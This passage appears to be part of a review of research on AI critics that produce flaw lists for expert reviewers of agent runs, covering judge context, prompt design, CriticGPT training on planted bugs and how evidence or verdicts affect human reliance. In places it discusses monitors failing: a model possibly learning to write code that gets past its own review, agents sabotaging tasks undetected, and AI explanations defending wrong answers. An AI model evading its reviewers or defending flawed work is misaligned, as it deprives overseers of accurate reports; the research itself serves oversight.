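A separate test suggests that the audit agent could have found more. Queen and colleagues gave it 50 claims from another report, 25 of which they had falsified, and it identified the false ones with an F1 score of 0.965 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The share of false claims was far higher than in most real work, and the agent had to check every claim. Still, a flaw list made by checking every claim might have helped the participants more than a conversation did.

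#### Translators with and without highlights

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler form of flaw list, in which words that might be wrong are highlighted without explanation. Twenty-four professional translators corrected machine translations of 64 documents, with about 8,700 words of source text. Six translators saw plain text, and the others saw the highlights. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed meaning or a changed number.

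Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the critical errors. They were not systematically faster, and average quality differed little between the groups. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some found the highlights distracting. The gain on critical errors is uncertain because the unaided group had only six translators. But if it is real, a test that measured only average quality, speed or satisfaction would have missed the main benefit.

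For the same reason, praise for AI reviews does not establish that they improve verdicts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses written feedback on a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents said the reviews flagged technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but they also complained that the reviews were too long and contained misreadings. These comments help with designing a flaw list, but they don't show how many papers received a better decision.

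*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) provides some evidence from everyday medical practice. It examines a tool that alerts clinicians to possible errors in their own decisions. In visits where the tool raised more alerts, clinicians who could see them spent time responding and appeared to make fewer treatment errors than clinicians without access. However, these clinicians had just seen the patient and already knew most of what they needed to judge an alert, while an expert who opens a 400-step agent run starts out knowing much less.

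#### An experiment in which AI help did not pay off

The largest experiment with researchers found no benefit from AI help. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science study, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT do most of the work.

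Teams without AI reproduced the results in 94% of cases and teams with an AI assistant in 91%. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports a difference of 0.7 errors per team (p = 0.017).

The events took place in 2024, and current models are much stronger. The teams also used ChatGPT as a general assistant, so they had to decide what to ask it and had no prepared list of suspected errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about flaw lists, but it does show that reviewers can have an AI model available for a whole working day and catch fewer serious mistakes than reviewers without one. Writing prompts and following up unhelpful answers may have left the teams less time to read the code, or they may have trusted ChatGPT when it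 found nothing wrong. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

### When the checking is worth the time

As a rough guide, a flaw list is worth adding if p × g × C is greater than t. Here p is the probability that the work contains a decisive mistake, g is the increase in the expert's chance of catching it with the list, C is the harm from missing it, and t is the effort of checking the flags, measured in the same units as C.

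Suppose one run in ten contains a decisive mistake and the list raises the chance of catching it by 18 percentage points, as it did for hidden flaws in the 2022 experiment. In 100 runs, the lists would help the expert correct 100 × 0.1 × 0.18 = 1.8 verdicts. At half an hour per list, the expert would spend 50 hours on checking, or about 28 hours for each corrected verdict. That much checking is reasonable for a shop that is about to email all its customers every week, since weekly emails drove away an extra 1,000 customers out of 10,000 in the trial, but not for a chart that only the manager will see.

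The 18 points are only a placeholder, because g varies with the reviewer and the work:

- It is small when the expert would find the mistake anyway, for instance in a ten-step run or in a calculation that takes a minute to repeat.
- It is probably larger when the work is too long to read or when recognising the mistake takes knowledge that the reviewer lacks.
- It can be negative because of anchoring or false alarms.

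The benefit of adding a flaw list should also be measured against the aid the expert already has. A manager whose detailed summary mentions the 3,000 deleted customers may gain less from a flaw list than one who has only read that the agent "cleaned" the data. The summary is usually worth keeping when the list is added, since a reader can't judge whether a deletion matters without knowing what the analysis was for.

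A flaw list is unlikely to help much if the critic has seen only the agent's final report. When Queen and colleagues took away the research record and gave the audit agent only the report containing the falsified claims, the audit agent's F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.268. The deletion at step 212 does not appear in the final report on the retention run, so a critic would need the full record to flag it.

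## Producing the flaw list

Anyone producing a flaw list must first decide what the critic reads, then what to ask it, how to train it and how many flags to keep. Much of the evidence comes from studies of AI judges, models that judge whether a piece of work contains an error. A critic makes the same judgment and then explains it in a flag.

### What the critic sees

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how much of an agent's work a judge needs to see. The agents looked up results and placed medical orders in a simulated patient-record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six AI models then judged the originals and copies separately.

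To avoid rewarding a judge that flags every run, Ghafouri measured discrimination (Δ), the share of faulty copies a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table gives averages for the six judges when they were told to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
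|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | -0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

If a planted error leaves the final answer unchanged, a judge that sees only the answer gets the same text for the faulty copy and the original, so its expected Δ is zero however capable it is. Answer-only judges still flagged more than half of the correct runs, so a long flaw list doesn't show that the critic had enough information. When judges saw the full record, Δ across all 416 faults was 0.75.

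Tool outputs contributed almost as much as tool calls. In the retention run, the calls show a command that deletes rows with an empty field, but only the outputs show that it removed 3,000 of 20,000 customers.

Showing the judge the agent's reasoning didn't improve discrimination overall, and for misreported medical values it lowered Δ by 0.18, to 0.45. Ghafouri did not test why, but a judge may check less carefully after reading a confident explanation. If the agent had written "removing incomplete records" at step 212, the deletion would have sounded routine. It may therefore be worth running the critic once without the reasoning. If every run omits the reasoning, the critic could miss some flaws, because agents sometimes admit to a shortcut there. Ghafouri planted the errors after the runs had finished, so the experiment could hardly measure the benefit of such admissions.

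#### Choosing what to leave out

Ghafouri's agents had at most eight rounds to finish a task. For a much longer run, such as one with 400 steps, one option is to give the critic only the relevant parts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this approach on AI-written answers based on source documents. They gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, or 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms.

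This shortcut would probably fail on the retention run. The report never mentions the deletion, so the passages closest to its claims would come from the steps that calculated retention. Selecting passages by their closeness to the claims works when the error is in a claim, but much less well when the report omits something.

Irrelevant material can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues found 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering recall by two to five percentage points.

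They also tested giving the judge a reference answer written by a person, which many people already have. The judge had to find false sentences in summaries of news articles. Given only the article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also had a good human-written summary of the same article, it flagged 70% of them. This is probably because two good summaries can select different facts. If a true sentence had no counterpart in the reference, the judge tended to treat it as unsupported, even though the article supported it.

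This result comes from one judge and one set of articles, although it held up in two repeat runs. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference improved the judge's accuracy. For the retention run, another analyst's figures of 45% and 43.2% would be very useful to a critic, because there is one right way to count the customers. But the analyst's full report might lead the critic to flag every harmless difference in charts, wording and choice of statistical test.

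A more expensive model doesn't make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 on claims that a document did or did not support. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

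Poorly informed flags are especially harmful if the agent revises its work before an expert sees it. In another of their experiments, AI models revised 1,080 responses after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the responses had to follow. The revisions fixed 90 violations of the instructions and introduced 331 new ones. When the models were told to revise without feedback, they fixed 98 violations and introduced 56.

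#### Code reviewers with and without the rest of the code

CriticGPT was given only a question and a short answer, but OpenAI's later code reviewer can search the whole repository (all the files of a software project) and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it was given only the changed lines. Experienced engineers rated the comments, which is some reassurance, but they had not written the code and did not maintain it.

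Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, have firmer evidence that the errors mattered. They collected code changes that had caused financial losses at a company with a short-video service, and checked whether an AI reviewer would have flagged the bug responsible. The reviewer found 24% of these bugs when it saw only the changed lines and 37% when it also saw the code that used the changed variables. Adding more code, including the functions the change relied on, raised this only to 39%, and that gain disappeared after the researchers filtered the comments. Judging by the percentages, the set had only about 45 bugs, and the models are now old.

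Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* that extra context also stopped helping after a point. Carelessly chosen context can be nearly useless. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes reviewers that were given code chosen by a search program. The code was often unrelated to the problem, and the reviewers reliably caught only what was visible in the change itself, such as spelling and style errors. The paper favours agents that look up what they need as they go. For the retention run, that would mean giving the critic the whole record in searchable form and access to the shop's database, so that it can look up what an empty account-status field means.

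### What to ask the critic

The simplest approach is to ask a judge whether anything is wrong. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad question like this with narrower ones. Doctors who used an AI note-writing service often complained that content was in the wrong section of a note. The researchers created this fault by moving or adding sentences in 40 reference notes, producing 126 faulty notes. They gave a judge either the complaint itself or a set of specific checks, such as whether the patient's history contained part of the treatment plan.

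Given only the broad complaint, the judge found the misplaced sentence in all 126 notes, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes (70%). With the specific checks, it found 109 of the 126, and each check flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes. On three of the four kinds of misplacement, Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate) was 0.30 for the broad complaint and averaged 0.72 for the specific checks.

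Much of that gap came from the extra care put into the specific prompts. When both versions had the same procedure, rules and examples, the specific checks still scored 0.19 to 0.26 higher on each of three models. The unaltered notes also had flaws, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been real errors. More seriously, the planted faults were neater than real ones. The specific checks had a precision of 24% and a recall of only 13% on misplacements that clinicians had marked in real notes.

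The single broad question worked better for deciding whether a note contained any misplaced content. False alarms from separate checks add up, so three independent checks that each flag 18% of clean notes would together flag about 45% of them. This may also explain why instructions mattered little in Ghafouri's study, where judges had to give one verdict on a whole run and changing their instructions moved Δ by at most 0.10. A broad question can therefore help reviewers choose which of thirty runs to examine, but a flaw list needs questions whose answers point to a particular place.

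For the retention run, a broad request might be "check whether the data handling was appropriate". More specific ones would be:

- For each step that removes records, how many did it remove, and how do they differ from the records that remain?
- Does the number of customers in the final calculation match the number at the start?
- Which step supports each claim in the report?

A short program could answer the question about the number of customers without an AI model, by comparing the 20,000 at the start with the 17,000 at the end. Ghafouri tested simple rules like this on the faulty medical runs. The rules alone caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The rules caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong medical codes, all of which the judges' votes caught.

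Asking the judge for evidence also helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point. Telling the judge what would count as an error reduced false alarms more than any other change to its input, but it did not help the judge find more errors, which required giving it the source.

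Asking the critic to write a neutral summary before looking for flaws, so that it understands the work first, might make the critic less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar with a judge that had to restate a long document before checking a summary of it, and its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. Most of the restatements were faithful. Having the judge restate its marking instructions instead lowered accuracy further, so the extra writing may have been the problem.

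#### Requests that change how much the critic complains

Some instructions mainly change how readily the model finds fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked GPT-4o whether programs met their requirements. On one set of short programming problems, also asking it to explain its verdict reduced the faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but increased the correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. A critic also has to explain each flag, so it may be just as quick to find fault.

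Suggesting how many errors there are is riskier still. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages containing language errors. The prompt stated an exact number of errors, which was either two too high or two too low. When the stated number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors. The counts from two Gemini models hardly changed, but they were too low throughout.

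Even giving the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it repeated that one and made up five more, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Asking for "the ten worst flaws" in the retention run would probably also produce made-up errors, because the run has only five.

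It is safer to ask the critic for every serious problem and to say that there may be none. A critic asked for only one problem can miss the important one, since it may rank problems differently from the expert. In experiments by Sun and colleagues on 1,438 code changes, a reviewer that named only the most important issue matched the human reviewer's eventual fix in 17.15% of cases. Listing all potential issues raised this to 21.83%, with an average of 3.1 comments. Part of the gain is because a longer list has more chances of a match.

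### Training a critic on planted bugs

A general-purpose model can write a flaw list without special training. The best-documented way of training a dedicated critic is still the one that McAleese and colleagues used for CriticGPT in 2024. They relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that they would rate highly. The process had four stages:

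1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 for overall quality and on the separate questions described earlier, such as whether it caught the planted bug.
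3. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. They then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, using a standard method called proximal policy optimisation.

Contractors could consult an existing critic while inserting bugs, to keep the bugs from being too easy to find. They were supposed to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this check but found that it made the bugs noticeably more subtle.

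Planted bugs give raters known flaws to judge a critique by. On ordinary code, a rater may not know whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether the critique has missed something serious, so the rating may depend on style. Trębacz (2025), who worked on CriticGPT and on OpenAI's later reviewer, described this difficulty in a talk. More than once, Trębacz had thought a comment on some old code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's investigation that it was right.

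A planted bug gives the rater a known flaw to check for. If the bug is on line 40, a critique has to explain the problem on that line to count as having found it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. The contractors also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug.

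More consistent ratings seem to produce a better critic. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings had led to a poor reward model. GPT-4 did the scoring for this comparison, so it is less solid than their results with human raters. The researchers also estimated that a critic without the special training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

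The same method could produce training examples for critics of agent runs. Someone could take a correct version of the retention analysis, insert a step that deletes customers with an empty account-status field, and write the flag a good critic should raise. Ghafouri produced the faulty medical runs in much the same way, but used them to test judges.

The drawback of planted errors is that a critic learns to look for the kinds that people planted. CriticGPT became more precise, but it learned to ignore types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search method described below, it was sometimes less comprehensive on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. A critic trained entirely on deleted records might do well on step 212 but never flag the significance test at step 330.

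Training a model in a subject does not replace training it to criticize work in that subject. One of Ghafouri's six judges was MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training. It discriminated less well than the ordinary version of the same size (Δ of 0.73 versus 0.81). It also failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which none of the other five judges missed.

#### OpenAI's internal reviewer

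OpenAI has since moved from CriticGPT to a reviewer trained as part of its Codex coding models. By late 2025, it reviewed every code change OpenAI's staff proposed and more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz and colleagues say training specifically for code review made its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

They keep this reviewer separate from the automated checks they use while training a model to write code. Those checks can be oversensitive, because no one has to look into their false alarms, and they can use extra information about the task. A reviewer that serves developers has to infer what the developer intended and avoid wasting the developer's time. Someone who adapts an automated grader to produce flaw lists for experts should therefore expect too many flags.

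The same model reviews the code and writes much of it, so it may miss its own mistakes or learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this in how developers responded to the reviewer's comments. Developers changed their code after 46% of the comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on changes written by people. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code as on code written by people.

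That is only weak reassurance, since the figures cover the problems the reviewer raised, not the ones it missed. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer of the bugs in AI-written code, and its performance on that code dropped faster when it had less time to think. A critic from a different developer might not share the agent's blind spots, but Ghafouri's judges from three model families made largely overlapping errors. Combining all six judges raised Δ only from 0.81 to about 0.85.

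### How long to make the list

A longer list is more likely to include the decisive mistake and also more likely to include false alarms and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlights, which are quotations from the code with a comment on each, so one highlight is roughly one flag. The search builds up critiques one highlight at a time:

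1. The program makes the critic open a quotation, so that it has to comment on a specific piece of the code. It generates n = 4 different versions of the critique.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best k = 2.
3. The program makes the critic open another quotation in each of the two. It generates four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques, and again keeps the best two.
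4. It repeats this until it has completed d = 4 rounds.

The opening round produces four critiques and each of the three later rounds produces eight. The total is n × (k × (d - 1) + 1) = 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidates. The program then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

reward + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.2 and three highlights, and another has a reward of 0.9 and five highlights. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. The two tie at a modifier of 0.15, and above that the longer one scores higher (1.9 to 1.8 at 0.2).

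In the retention run, the shorter critique might contain only the three nitpicks, and the longer one might also flag steps 118 and 212. The reward model could score the longer one lower for its false alarm about step 118 and give too little credit for catching the decisive mistake at step 212. A higher modifier would then favour the longer critique, which includes both the decisive mistake and the false alarm.

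McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two to five highlights, and used four highlights for most of their results. They did not know which setting would help reviewers most. The search also depended on the training. With the same search and reward model, ordinary ChatGPT became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

Newer models don't need such machinery, because they adjust the length of the list when told to. Trębacz and colleagues moved their reviewer along the same trade-off by varying its instructions, from reporting only problems that were critical and certain to sharing as many findings as possible.

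#### Deciding which flags to keep

OpenAI chose to put precision ahead of recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved - cost of checking - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the critic assigns its flag on step 212 only a 30% chance of being correct, but a correct flag would save the shop the equivalent of 6,000 minutes of work. If checking the flag takes 5 minutes and acting on a false alarm would waste another 10, the flag is worth 0.3 × 6,000 - 5 - 0.7 × 10 = 1,788 minutes. The flag on the unlabelled axis is certain to be correct, but it takes 5 minutes to check and fixing the label saves perhaps one, so it is worth -4 minutes. A rule that kept only the flags rated as certain would keep the axis flag and drop the one on step 212.

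Favoring precision therefore makes more sense for a developer who receives comments on every small change than for an expert who has one important run to approve. The expert can accept several doubtful flags if each concerns something that could reverse the verdict.

Shortening the flaw list by the critic's own ranking is risky. Lu and colleagues had their reviewer score the severity of each of its comments. They discarded apparent nitpicks and invented problems, then kept only the highest-scoring comments that remained.

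| Comments kept | Costly bugs found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 94% |
| After discarding apparent nitpicks and inventions | 33% | 92% |
| Top 10 | 33% | 91% |
| Top 5 | 26% | 90% |
| Top 3 | 18% | 90% |

Cutting the full list to the top three lost half of the bugs that had cost the company money, and nine out of ten comments were still false alarms or irrelevant. Current models would do better on both counts, but this is a reason to avoid a fixed limit of three flags. Having another AI model recheck the comments reduced false alarms more but also discarded good flags. In a version with several reviewers, rechecking cut the false-alarm rate from 88% to 75% and the share of bugs found from 31% to 20%.

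Critics sometimes drop flaws from the list without being told to. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that keeps a log while it examines a scientific paper and then writes a review. Its reviews caught 27% of the errors that researchers had planted in 115 papers, and some of the errors they missed were in the log. Saving the critic's working notes would at least let someone recover such errors.

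Sun and colleagues found a more promising way to prune. They combined the comments from two reviews, one with surrounding code and one without, which raised the share of cases that matched the human fix to 28.00% but left an average of 7.2 comments per change. They then had another model revise the code in response to each comment. They dropped comments that led to no revision and merged those that led to similar revisions. This cut the average to 3.1 comments and kept nearly all of the benefit.

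An expert's assistant could do something similar for the retention run by correcting each suspected error and repeating the analysis. Correcting the spelling at step 31 or the axis label at step 365 leaves the 8% unchanged, so those flags could go at the bottom of the list. Restoring the customers deleted at step 212 reverses the result, so that flag could go at the top. This would not work for the flag on random assignment, because no recalculation can show how the shop chose its two groups. Such flags need to stay on the list until someone asks the shop.

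## Deciding what to show with each flag

A flag on the retention run could be as short as "step 212 is wrong". The critic could also add other information:

- its reasoning, such as "customers with an empty field have probably left, so deleting them makes retention look higher"
- its confidence, such as "85% certain"
- the evidence, such as the command that deletes the rows, the output showing that 20,000 rows became 17,000, and the database guide's entry for the account-status field

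What is shown with each flag affects over-reliance, or accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes two approaches to reducing it. Some designs encourage people to examine the evidence themselves, while others use explanations or statements of certainty to help people judge how reliable the AI is. Showing evidence has worked better in the experiments so far, although few participants were experts.

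### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. It used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

They also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of correctly formatted runs that agreed with that verdict, so 24 agreeing runs out of 40 correctly formatted ones would give 60%.

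The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

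The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was worse at judging them. They compared ten groups of about 72 workers. One worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows three of them.

| What workers saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
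|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

Showing the AI's evidence without its verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes found useful quotations but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Similarly, a critic that noticed the deletion at step 212 but judged it harmless could still help an expert by showing the deletion.

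Showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this harm. Workers who saw the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong, even though the score for these sentences was never above 62%. Workers who saw only the verdict did slightly worse too. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment does not show that a verdict alone is safe.

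Two other forms of help made little difference: search results without selected quotations, and a debate in which workers saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and workers may have ignored it.

The evidence group did significantly better than the unaided group, the debate group and the group that saw verdicts with confidence scores. Its lead over the remaining groups was not significant. The results therefore support showing evidence more strongly than they support hiding everything else.

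The researchers repeatedly warned workers that the AI's output could be misleading, but this did not solve the problem. In a separate test, they doubled the hourly pay of workers who reached 80% accuracy, but workers who saw reasoning and verdicts still did worse when the AI was wrong. Every form of help also slowed workers down, and evidence was among those that slowed them most.

#### What practice changed

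Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from workers who saw the evidence, to test how well people and the AI could do together. The workers' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. Workers from earlier rounds could take part, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

A later round supports this explanation. Unaided workers averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. Showing workers the evidence no longer made a significant difference, while showing them the full output with reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided workers and 90.5% with workers who saw the evidence.

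Experts are probably more like these practised workers than the beginners. If so, good evidence may do little to improve their judgment of a single claim, and a confident wrong verdict may still do harm. But the workers always knew which sentence to check. An expert reviewing 400 steps also needs to know where to look, and a flag can help with that at any level of skill.

### Explanations that defend the work

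Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared evidence with explanations in a task like checking a report against its source. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-written answers to questions about three conservation articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the full article, the three passages whose wording best matched the answer, or another AI's explanation.

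| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from published averages) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with explanations accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Confidence hardly differed either. Someone who looked only at accuracy, confidence and speed might have chosen the explanations and missed that people who had them caught about half as many errors.

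These explanations were unusually misleading. The researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. They told participants that the AI would check whether the answer was correct. The AI was therefore more like an agent defending its own report than an honest critic. Participants who saw explanations also couldn't open the article.

The results are a reason to be careful with an aid's favorable judgments, such as "requirement met." A wrong one can lead an expert to approve a false report, which is usually worse than rejecting a correct step because of a wrong flag.

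People don't always use the evidence available to them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI less tended to use the evidence more (r = -0.29), while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations more (r = 0.26). One participant wrote that they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the readers who most need the evidence may be the least likely to click on a link to it. For serious flags, printing the key lines next to the flag is safer than only linking to them.

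### Court files with verdicts and page references

Reviewers can also do well when they see verdicts, explanations and evidence together. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In debt-collection cases, court staff have about four minutes per case to check that the plaintiff's file meets a list of legal requirements. An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

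In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then each reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file. The files averaged about 55 pages. All participants had the same checklist of requirements. For each item, the assisted group also saw a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations with links to the relevant pages.

The assistant chose its quotations first. A program then searched the file for each one and discarded any it couldn't find. The assistant wrote its recommendation and explanation from the quotations that remained. This prevents invented quotations, although a real quotation can still fail to support the conclusion.

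Errors fell by 62% on the requirement about the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, by 48% on the debtor's address and by 47% on the date of the last payment. Review was 24% to 34% faster on the five requirements where the time saving was statistically significant. The four largest time savings were on requirements that involved searching several pages for a particular fact.

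Most of the reduction in errors came from fewer wrongful rejections. For the written-off balance, the published rates imply that wrongful rejections fell from about 26 to 9 in 204 reviews, and missed defects from 3 to 2. For the debtor's address, assisted reviewers caught 12 of 19 defects and unaided reviewers caught 13.

Assistance improved defect detection most on the requirement that the plaintiff not ask for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint, although total errors on that requirement fell by only 5%. Unaided reviewers caught about 11 of 18 defects and assisted reviewers about 17, but assisted reviewers also rejected a few more valid requests. These numbers are small, and some files appeared in more than one review. Still, as with the translators' highlights, most of the benefit was not visible in the average.

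Assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes but tended to do slightly worse than unaided reviewers on the items the assistant got wrong. The experiment had no group that saw quotations without recommendations, so it can't show whether the recommendations helped or the quotations alone would have been enough.

Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that pointing readers to the source can help more than condensing it, although the highlights did not mark suspected errors as a flaw list would.

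### When a verdict is worth adding

The court assistant was much more reliable than DeepMind's fact-checker was on the difficult sentences, which may explain why its verdicts did less harm. The averages from Jain and colleagues give a rough idea of how reliable an AI has to be. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised workers' accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, the additions improve average accuracy when

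6.7 × a > 19 × (1 - a)

This is true when a is greater than about 0.74. On the 280 sentences, a was 0.605, so the additions hurt. The court assistant was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. Jain and colleagues also found that some of the more leading forms of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, which is consistent with the formula.

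The threshold would differ for experts or for agent runs, and it doesn't account for some errors being more serious than others. But it is still a reason to test a critic's precision before displaying its verdicts prominently. Only 67% of the flags on the retention run point to real errors, which would be below the threshold.

### From single sentences to long work

The evidence for a sentence often fits into a few quotations, but the evidence about a step in an agent run may be scattered across the run. An expert who saw only the join at step 118 might conclude that it counted some customers twice. They would also need to see step 97, which had already merged the duplicate accounts. Irons and colleagues found a hint of this problem when answers were lists or summaries. People with three passages were less accurate than people with the full article, although the difference was not significant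 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Reviewers of long work also can't rely on the AI to identify which parts need human attention. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the DeepMind results to nine datasets, including questions about long texts and records of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task. Sending people the questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. On the three datasets about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

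The participants were not experts, who might have added more. Even so, it would be risky to give an expert only the steps that a critic is unsure about. A critic could be certain that the deletion at step 212 was routine cleaning, and the expert would then not see that step.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. This improved accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but produced no significant gain on the others. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right, so offering alternatives is not enough to make people weigh them equally.

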